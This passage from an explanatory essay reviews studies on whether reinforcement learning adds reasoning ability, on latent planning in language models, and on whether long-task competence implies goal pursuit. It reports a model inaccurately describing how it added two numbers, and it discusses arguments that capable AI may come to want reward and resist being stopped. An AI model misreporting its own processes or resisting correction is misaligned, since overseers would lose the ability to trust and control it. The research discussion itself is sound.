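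A weakness of the bit count is that the total depends heavily on the starting point. The earlier calculation for a 500-token proof gave a random string one chance in 10^2,500 of matching it. If Byrnes had started there, pretraining would supply 99.9% of the bits, although the trained model would be the same. Most of the bits come from learning to produce language instead of gibberish. Suppose that a model able to write fluent mathematical English, but ignorant of mathematics, would find a correct proof with probability 10^−10. Fluency would then account for 133 of pretraining's 156 bits and mathematics for only 23. Post-training's 8 bits would be about a quarter of the bits that concern mathematics. The 10^−10 is as invented as Byrnes's own figures, but the example shows how much pretraining's share depends on what counts as the ability.

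Pretraining's percentage share is even more misleading for long tasks. Suppose a project needs ten such proofs in a row, and one wrong proof ruins it. Before any post-training, the chance of success is 0.001^10, or 10^−30. After all of it, the chance is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. Pretraining's share of the bits is still 95%, because each gain in bits is ten times as large. Yet nobody could ever sample the 10^30 attempts that one success would have taken on average before post-training, while the 170,000 it would take now are expensive but possible. The percentage doesn't show that both kinds of training were necessary.

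If a program can check each proof separately, the base model needs about 1,000 attempts per proof, or 10,000 for the project, and the fully trained model about 33. On these figures, post-training stores in the weights most of the search that an outer loop would otherwise have to do.

### Why reward needs something to work on

In GRPO, a popular algorithm for this kind of training, the model makes several attempts at each problem and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and the tokens in failed attempts less likely.

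When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem. At Byrnes's success rate of 0.1%, about one group of eight in 125 would contain a success, while at 10^−50 practically none would. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, could learn from scratch by playing. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the space of possible texts is far too large for a language model to do the same, so the model depends on pretraining to produce attempts worth rewarding.

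*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states the limit more strictly, saying that standard training cannot reach outputs whose initial probability is exactly zero. This rules out very little, because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. In practice, the limit is the number of attempts a developer can run.

### The evidence that reward only selects

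If reward adds ability, a trained model should solve problems that its base model can't solve even with many attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' pass@k at large *k*, up to 128 on some tests and 1,024 on others. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and versions of these models trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better at *k* = 1, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at *k* = 128.

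They also followed a single training run, in which they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. On those problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% over 450 steps, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On 821 held-back problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. But when they compared six training algorithms on MATH500, an easier test, all six trained models finished slightly ahead of the base model at *k* = 256, so "matching or passing" is a fairer summary than "passing".

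*Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that when a task has few possible answers, lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes after many attempts. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to problems it rarely solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for five of six in a filtered part of AIME 2024.

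One problem in the paper gives the number of people in a town who own various things and asks how many own all four. In a solution printed as correct, the 7-billion-parameter base model sets up an equation, gets a negative number of people, and writes that there must be an error. It tries again, reaches the equation 900 = 1,924, and gives up on that approach too. On the third attempt it gets 73, the right answer. The method is right, but the model adds up the owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and makes another error of exactly 100 in the number it subtracts, so the two errors cancel. The solution shows that a model can learn to propose, test and drop candidates in writing without any reward for getting answers right.

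The set of solved problems hardly changed either. Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Coding tests, where guessing is almost impossible, gave similar results. However, the coding models started from versions that had already been post-trained, so the coding results do not isolate what pretraining contributed.

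Other experiments support the view that reinforcement learning often brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning, when it always chose the most likely token, but got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which replacing the base model's choices with the trained model's at a few decisive tokens recovered most of the trained model's accuracy. In one case, a short opening such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain. This fits Byrnes's figures quite well, since eight bits is the information in eight yes-or-no choices.

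Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every *k*, so a network of that size could solve more problems than the base model did. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacked a source of solutions that the model didn't already produce.

### The evidence that reward also adds

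These results are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what is in a commercial model's pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by making all the data themselves. They trained small models, with 100 million weights, on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then used reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

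On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations did raise pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42 points. These training problems were just beyond the pretraining range, and the base model could still solve some of them in 128 attempts. The researchers call this region the model's "edge of competence". The improvement extended to problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Training on easier problems has no new ability to add, and on much harder ones there are no successes to reward.

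They ran a similar test on unfamiliar settings, such as moving from a story about a zoo to one about a school. When simple examples from the new setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to that setting. At 1%, it did, even for the longest problems.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, showed how new abilities could come from improving old ones. They invented four algebraic systems. One imitates an Enigma machine by adding letters as if they were numbers and wrapping round from Z to A, so combining B, C, Z with B, B, B gives C, D, A. They rewarded models only for single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%.

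As in the ten-proof project, the explanation is that the success rates of the steps multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%. If training raises each step to 70%, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or 17%. Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability. A sceptic can reply that a model with a 0.24% success rate already has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 99% chance in 2,000. Most of the starting models had also been through some post-training, so the experiment is better evidence of how reward builds on skills than of where the skills came from.

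A third study, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), looked for new abilities hidden by the falling averages. A model with a one-in-eight chance of solving a problem on each attempt is already almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of methods the model uses and so stop it from solving other problems. Since a typical run keeps training on such problems, pass@256 may fall even while the model learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

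They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 rounds, each covering the whole set, and tested it on 976 others. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts. After two rounds of training, the model could solve 70 of the 265. By the end, it could solve 38 of them, but could no longer solve 152 problems that the base model could. Between rounds 5 and 20, average pass@1 on the two larger tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

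The evidence for the gains is weaker than the evidence for the losses. If training doesn't change a model's ability, a single success across two batches of 256 attempts, one before training and one after, is equally likely to fall in either batch. Only 27 of the 70 newly solvable problems had two or more correct attempts, and only three had five or more, the level at which chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By contrast, 32 of the lost problems had at least five correct attempts before training. Chen and colleagues also built a training method that concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. It raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the score stayed within half a point of the base model's. The method did better than ordinary training mostly because the model stopped losing solutions.

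Cai and colleagues reported larger gains with a curriculum. They measured which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it some help with those near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve, applied reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. Across five starting models with 7 or 8 billion weights, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In 226 of the 538 cases where a starting model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts, the problem became solvable.

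The help consisted of 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model in each round, so reward alone did not produce these gains. Yue and colleagues had already found that a teacher's reasoning extends what a model can do. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and only 16.7% within 256 attempts. A limit on answer length may have cut its attempts short, in which case part of any gain could come from learning to finish within the limit. Still, ordinary reinforcement learning without a teacher did sometimes extend what a model could solve. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

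### How both results can be true

A made-up test with three problems can reproduce most of these findings. The model often solves the first problem already. It solves the second only by an unusual method, which training makes rarer. The third is a chain of five steps, and training raises the chance of getting each step right from 30% to 70%.

| Problem | Chance per attempt, before and after training | pass@256, before and after training |
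|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10%, then 80% | 100%, then 100% |
| Unusual method | 1%, then 0.05% | 92%, then 12% |
| Five-step chain | 0.24%, then 17% | 46%, then 100% |
| Average | 4%, then 32% | 80%, then 71% |

The averages show that training made the model more reliable but narrowed what it could do, while the chain shows that the model also gained an ability. Which effect is larger depends on the mix of problems in the test. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It treats training as a change in how often a model chooses each strategy, and derives conditions under which the set of problems the model can solve within a fixed number of attempts grows or shrinks.

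The length of training also matters, although the evidence is mixed. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, calculate that the expected push on a token is proportional to its current probability. The probability of a good but rare token therefore hardly changes at first, while good tokens that are already common become more common. Once the common ones are close to certain, the rare ones may become more likely. On this account, the range of problems a model can solve shrinks early in training and may expand later. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites a project called ProRL as evidence that prolonged training can make new problems solvable. But in the run by Chen and colleagues, the gains came early and the losses built up. Perhaps the model had little left to explore after going over the same 7,500 problems 20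 times.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what it means for an ability to be in the base model already. The meaning is clear when the base model solves a competition problem once in 200 attempts, and anyone with enough computing power can check that. For the ten-proof project, it would mean succeeding once in 10^30 attempts, which nobody can check. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large *k*, even random tokens would contain the solution. Saying that pretraining had made the solution possible therefore helps the critics less as tasks get longer.

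### What small models can show about large ones

None of these experiments used a frontier model. The largest model had 32 billion weights. The training runs were also short: Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps on a single machine with four graphics processors. Companies seldom release the base versions of their strongest models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on them.

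Some of the findings should hold at any size, because they follow from arithmetic or from how the training works. If every attempt fails, GRPO has no success to reinforce. If a task has many steps, a small improvement in each makes a large difference to the overall result. The proportions are much less likely to carry over. A stronger base model can occasionally solve harder problems, so training has more successes to reinforce. Developers can also keep supplying new problems at the edge of what the model can do, and let it act over many steps with feedback. Yue and colleagues say that more training and this kind of interaction might change their result.

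What a model learns from prediction is also becoming harder to separate from what it learns from reward. Many developers now add mid-training, in which the model still predicts text, but the text is closer to the problems that reinforcement learning will use. Zhang and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning gave scores 10.8 points higher on the hardest problems than using it all for reinforcement learning. If some of the mid-training text consists of successful solutions from an earlier model, the new base model learns by prediction what the earlier model learned from reward. A high pass@k for the new base model would then not show that human writing had been enough to teach the ability.

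For problems the length of a competition question, critics can fairly say that prediction supplied most of the ability, since base models solve many of them and even correct their own mistakes. For the longest and hardest work, reward may have made the difference between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding, so a frontier model's success there is weaker evidence against the necessity claim. Reward could have helped without teaching these models to search, because making each step more reliable can reduce the need to try alternatives. Rewarding the habit of testing and dropping candidates, however, would increase search. Pass@k can't distinguish between these effects, because it counts correct answers and not how the model reached them.

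## Whether models plan internally without saying so

Critics of the necessity claim observe that language models solve problems without any visible plan, but a model's text can be a poor guide to what happens inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59 and then explain its method. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. In fact, one part of the network had estimated the sum while another had worked out the last digit, and combining the two results gave 95. A model that misdescribes how it added two numbers could also plan without saying so.

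Predicting the next token can require a little planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the noun will be "accountant" but "a" if it will be "bookkeeper", so a model can't choose the article well without some idea of the noun. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's findings, one of the researchers makes the same point with "an astronomer" and calls this very small-scale planning.

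In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model is doing latent planning if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to write it and also shapes the text leading up to it. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent "Austin". This counts as latent planning only if the representation also helps to cause the next word, "is", and it probably doesn't, because "is" would follow whatever the capital was. By contrast, a representation of "accountant" could help to cause the "an" before it, because the article depends on the noun.

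### How researchers look for a hidden plan

For each token a language model processes, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has 64 layers that each produce 5,120 numbers, or about 330,000 per token. Nobody can read a plan directly from these numbers, so researchers use indirect methods.

In probing, researchers collect a model's hidden states from many texts and train a simple classifier to predict, from each state, a word the model wrote later in the same text. If the classifier does better than chance, the states contain some information about the later word.

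Steering changes a model's hidden state while it is writing. To steer a poem from one rhyme to another, researchers average the states for lines that end in words like "pain", subtract the average for lines that end in words like "sick", and add the difference at the same place in a new poem. Activation patching copies a state from one run of the model into another. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models a first line ending in "fright" and copied in a state from a run where the line ended in "fear". One model continued "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear", a word that wasn't in its prompt.

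Probing is the weakest of these methods because a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model writes, and probing cannot show whether the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen also give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning.

The same problem affects an experiment with random numbers in Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*. They had two models with 7 and 8 billion weights write sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights, and tried to predict later guesses from earlier hidden states. Predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But predictions three places ahead improved as the sequence grew, until they explained nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it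 in the other. The researchers think this shows the models settling into a plan. But the models always chose the most likely token, so the sequences may simply have fallen into a pattern, as in the counting example.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models with 24 to 32 billion weights write 2,000 stories, and used another model to mark 23,355 important events. Each event received one or more of three labels, for a change within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. Predictions from the writing models' hidden states were better than guesses based on how common each label was, for at least the next four events. But a reader could also make a good guess from the story so far, and the hidden states were reliably better than predictors trained on the text alone only for the very next event.

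They also tried steering two of the models towards or away from events that change relationships. Steering worked in OLMo at high strengths, with some loss of quality. It didn't work in a smaller trial in Gemma, the model whose hidden states had predicted events best.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence for latent planning comes from a rhyming couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

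To see what happened, they trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the original. It contained 30 million "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in the original model, it wrote a line with a different structure, ending in "habit".

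They also inserted representations of words unrelated to the poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, they tried the same intervention at each token, and it worked only at the line break. These results meet both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition, since changing the representation changed the last word and the words leading up to it.

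It is harder to say how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successes.

Anthropic later found a similar plan in a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The description of the state at the line break after "grab it" mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to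 "cheese". They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states and steered the model with the difference between them. The steered model wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

The edit succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced nonsense. Opus 4.6 may also have seen this couplet in training, since Anthropic had published it the year before, so it could be partly remembering "rabbit". Even so, the edits show that the model's state at the line break influences what it writes.

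### Smaller models often improvise

A good rhyme doesn't show that a model planned it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights. The model completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes about as well as Haiku's line. They looked for features that pointed to a later word and checked whether suppressing those features removed that word and changed both the next token and the words in between. They found no features that met all these criteria. The features that favoured "habit" responded to sounds and to words of compulsion such as "had to grab", and they affected the output only at the last step.

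The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which is number 1 in Python because counting starts from 0. Features for that "1" were already active when the model was about to write a comma, eight tokens before the "1" appeared. With those features suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never specified which element to sort by, and failed the test. Of 60 tasks that the model solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and could not classify the other 36.

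They then tested the base version of the model on the 24 tasks they had classified. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, its features pointed both to a "2" that belonged in the correct formula and to a minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. Pretraining alone therefore produced some latent planning, and post-training seems to have improved the choice of target.

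Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size, using five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always chose "a" over "an", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Features representing the upcoming noun, such as "accountant", helped cause the choice of "an". When the researchers switched these features off, the models became less likely to write "an". When they made the features five times stronger in cases where a model had failed, its performance improved sharply. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because a model can write the more common article without planning.

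The second task makes it less likely that the models treat "an accountant" as one long word. A model reads that there were five dogs and four went away, and has to continue "Now there" with "is" or "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out that one dog remained, but they failed to use that answer when choosing the verb just before it, and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

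Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and the Qwen models did little of it. Steering the larger models at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme of the second. To test whether the rest of the second line had prepared for the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed its last word and had the steered model fill the gap. They did the same with the line written before steering. The steered model produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the steered line had not made that rhyme easier to reach. The models seemed to start the second line with little planning for its ending and look back for the rhyme as the end approached. In a few cases, features for a word such as "night" did shape a short phrase like "in the night".

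Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a conclusion more favorable to internal planning after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Every model still produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an" when a question had answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". They concluded that this kind of planning is universal and present even in the smallest models they tested.

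The two results on couplets are less contradictory than they look, because a test for any effect above chance will find planning in more models than a test that requires the whole line to lead up to the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also traced the rhyme in Gemma-2 9B to two attention heads, parts of the network that bring information from earlier tokens, and found that these usually mattered towards the end of the line. In one couplet, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Steering it towards a different rhyme made "sun and rain" the favoured ending, so the plan covered about three words.

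### Where the plan is

The strength of the evidence also depends on where steering works. If a model improvises by looking back at the first line when it needs a rhyme, changing the hidden state of that line's last word would change the rhyme even though the model had no plan, just as changing the word in the prompt would. An effect at the line break is better evidence of planning. The line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must come from something the network has already computed.

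Ma and Rui compared the line break with the last word of the first line in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break, most clearly in the larger models. In Gemma-3-27B, patching in a different state at the line break switched the rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer. In every other model, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, this had almost no effect, although patching the last word of the first line worked well in most of them. Probes alone would therefore have suggested that several models used a plan at the line break, when only one did.

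Five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B accounted for about 90% of the effect, so the researchers had found a specific mechanism. But they tested only five pairs of prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. Llama-3.1-70B didn't use this mechanism even though it has more than twice as many weights, so size alone doesn't explain which models plan.

### How many steps fit in one pass

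Rhymes show that a model can aim at a later word, but they require little reasoning about how to get there. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task with a known number of steps. The model receives a list of all the connections that make up several paths of equal length from one starting point. It must name the first stop on the path to a given target, without writing anything else. If the paths are S–A–D–G, S–B–E–H and S–C–F–I and the target is H, the answer is B. All the first stops look alike, so the model has to connect the target with the start.

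The researchers trained models on one path length at a time and rewarded only the final answer. A tiny network managed three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, but it reached seven with its written reasoning turned off and a few examples in the prompt. These limits are generous in that the researchers counted any score reliably better than guessing as success. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write the steps down solved twenty-step problems, the longest in the test, after only 20 training updates.

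The limit seems to come mainly from what models learn in training. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, but models trained directly on eight-step problems never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small networks learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of short and long problems. Training on such mixtures might therefore produce deeper latent planning than these results suggest.

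### Anticipating a word and comparing plans

None of this is plan search yet. A model that writes "an" because "accountant" is coming represents one future word but does not compare it with alternatives.

To show that a language model searches for plans internally, researchers would have to find at least two candidate plans inside it and a representation of each plan's predicted result. They could then change the predicted result of one plan, without changing the plan itself, and see whether the model switched to the other. None of the studies of text described here has done this.

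Haiku's poem comes fairly close to search, since "rabbit" and "habit" were both active and suppressing one led the model to use the other. But there is no evidence that the model worked out the line each word would lead to and judged which was better. It may have favoured "rabbit" because the word fits both the sound of "grab it" and the subject of carrots. The base version of Gemma also had competing targets when writing code, and it followed the wrong one, with no sign that it had checked where the formula led.

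Path-finding seems more likely to require comparing branches, but a network can avoid this by starting from the target. In the example above, only E connects into H, and only B connects into E. When the tiny network in Xu and colleagues' experiment succeeded with three or more branches, its attention followed the correct path backwards in this way. With two branches, its attention was evenly spread, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it may have checked one branch and chosen the other if the first failed. That would be a very small search, but the attention was just as even when the network failed the task.

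Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked directly for alternative paths in models' hidden states. They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-3 on graphs with two correct paths from start to goal and one decoy. They compressed the hidden states and the paths into small sets of codes and measured the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Before a model wrote its answer, its hidden states held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not take as about the decoy. On longer paths the ratio fell to 1.45 and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

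These networks therefore kept some information about a solution they didn't use. But both correct paths lead to the goal, so a network that marked every point connected to the goal would hold information about both without comparing them. Like probing, mutual information also doesn't show that the unused path affected the choice.

The same study found that how far ahead a model looks depends on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the initial computation shared with later decisions fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. On path-finding, it stayed high. For short paths, it was higher for the second intermediate stop than for the first, as would be expected if the network worked backwards from the goal.

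Outside language, Nainani and colleagues cite work on the chess program Leela, whose network represented good moves up to three turns ahead. So a network can learn to look ahead in a single pass when its task rewards doing so.

### How much this weakens the objection

Predicting one token at a time without writing down a plan doesn't show that a model has no plan. Haiku represented a rhyme internally before it began the line, and even a base model with 2 billion weights anticipated parts of its code. But these studies don't show that the models search for plans. None of them shows a model choosing between courses of action based on their results, and a plan for a rhyme extends only to the end of the line. Pessimists who cite latent planning to defend the claim that search is necessary need evidence of much more extensive planning.

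Researchers have not looked for internal planning in the models where it would matter most. Nearly all the models whose internals they studied had between 0.6 and 70 billion weights, and many had fewer than 15 billion. The models that solve research problems are much larger. Opus 4.6 is an exception in size, but the evidence that it plans comes from a couplet, which is little evidence of how a model finds a difficult proof.

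The trends don't establish whether larger models plan internally. Planning increased with size in the Qwen models, but Llama-3.1-70B didn't use the plan at the line break, and GPT-5.4 reached only two steps more than GPT-4o. Training may matter as much as size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so poor planning does little harm. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistakes. The strongest models have had far more reinforcement learning than most of those in these experiments, so they might have learned to plan internally, but they might equally have learned to plan in written reasoning, where it is easier.

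An invisible plan could also explain less of a model's success on a long problem than on a short one. Later passes through the network can use hidden states from earlier ones, but information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A chain of dependent steps longer than the number of layers therefore has to pass through the words the model writes. If a model answers a short question without showing a plan, that is almost no evidence that it didn't have one. If it solves a problem that takes hundreds of dependent steps without proposing or comparing alternatives in its text, the critic has a better case. Even then, the words could carry information that a reader wouldn't recognise as part of a plan.

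## Whether problem-solving comes with coherent goal pursuit

Researchers have to look inside a network to find a hidden plan, but a goal should also be visible in how a model responds to obstacles. Critics of the necessity claim think language models show little sign of having goals, since they mostly solve the problem they are given and then stop.

### Soares on long tasks and wanting

Critics were asking when people who had expected AI to have goals would admit their surprise that language models didn't seem to have any. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the models were also bad at long tasks, and argued that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". MIRI's later argument about long tasks is based on this post.

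Soares used "wanting" in a behavioural sense, to mean goal pursuit regardless of what is going on inside the AI. He illustrated this with an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to say that it does.

Long real-world tasks bring many surprises, and a system that drifted towards a new target after each one would rarely reach its original target. Soares concluded that anything that reliably succeeds at such tasks must keep returning to the same target. He thought this was almost a tautology, and that an AI that mastered long tasks without wanting things more strongly would be a contradiction or at least "an extreme surprise". On this view, we should have expected weak models to have weak wants.

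He added that the target need not be the one developers trained the AI to reach, just as humans invented birth control even though evolution had shaped them to reproduce.

One way to avoid building an AI that wants things might be to have it write a plan for people to carry out. In the discussion of the post, another commenter quoted Soares's answer to this idea, which was that a reasoner is a compressed plan. Suppose a biologist will run ten experiments, each with ten possible results. A plan written in advance would have to specify the tenth experiment for each of the billion possible combinations of the first nine results. Some of those results would call for new concepts, so the planner would have to work out what to think about discoveries that nobody will make. The biologist only has to think about the nine results that actually occur.

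For the same reason, nobody can write down a whole winning game of chess before the first move. Soares expected that an AI asked for such a plan would find none, run out of time or memory, recommend running a reasoner, or ask for new observations and suggest one action at a time. An AI that finds no plan or runs out of time or memory is useless. In the other cases, a reasoner is still working as events unfold, and people still have to make sure it is safe.

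The argument about compression convincingly shows that something has to respond to events as they happen, but it doesn't follow that this thing must also hold the goal.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, made roughly this objection in the comments. Suppose a system is good at saying which action would best achieve some outcome X. To find out whether it wants X, he suggested asking it which action would best achieve a different outcome, Y. If it answers equally well, it may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which outcomes.

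A car's navigation system illustrates the difference. It calculates a new route whenever the driver misses a turn, so in Soares's sense it wants to reach the address, at least weakly. But the driver can enter another address at any time, and the system will direct the car there instead.

Christiano said that agents built from language models already behaved like this. If someone prompted them to achieve something, they would suggest ways around obstacles, and nobody disputed that. Arguments for catastrophe depend on a different kind of wanting, which people can't choose or reliably test for. He thought that Soares's case relied on switching between these two meanings of "want". In the first sense, an AI that completes a long task wants to complete it by definition. The claim that an AI that wants something will undermine attempts to stop it holds only if "wants" means more than that. Christiano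 also pressed Soares to name a task that AI could not do without wanting things, and thought the steady improvement at longer tasks should already have changed some minds.

Christiano did expect more powerful systems to want things, though for a different reason. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different situations would probably come to want reward, or something that usually comes with it. He expected this tendency to grow as models become more competent, but saw no special connection with the length of the task. If he is right, whether a model wants things depends more on how developers trained it than on how long it can work.

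Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, questioned the argument about compressed plans. People can ask a reasoner for the next good action, see what happens, and ask again. He imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help. If that AI came to want anything, it would more likely want a good rating for the current hour than success in month six. The long-term goal would belong to the people rating its work. Greenblatt compared this to a company in which a manager with long-term aims directs employees who think only about their current task.

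Another commenter objected that companies work because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. Rating each hour separately may also make the AI worse at its work, since a rater may mark down a dull experiment whose value becomes clear only months later. Greenblatt accepted that the loss in performance might be large but thought nobody had shown that it was. He also said his reassurance would no longer apply if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people and from software designed by people. Developers have since shifted considerably further toward reinforcement learning.

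Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, defended a milder version of Soares's view, in which wanting is a matter of degree. He thought a language model already wants things if developers have given it suitable post-training, a goal in the prompt and software that keeps it acting, and that future systems would want things more strongly. He agreed that an AI that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want something. He proposed settling whether wanting increases with ability at long tasks before asking whether people will be able to see and control what AI wants.

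Kokotajlo's version is easier to defend than the claim of near-tautology, but less follows from it. A model could pursue goals very persistently and still not support the argument for danger if its users can always change the goal or limit what the model does to reach it, so persistence and control need separate tests.

### Whether models use the ability they have

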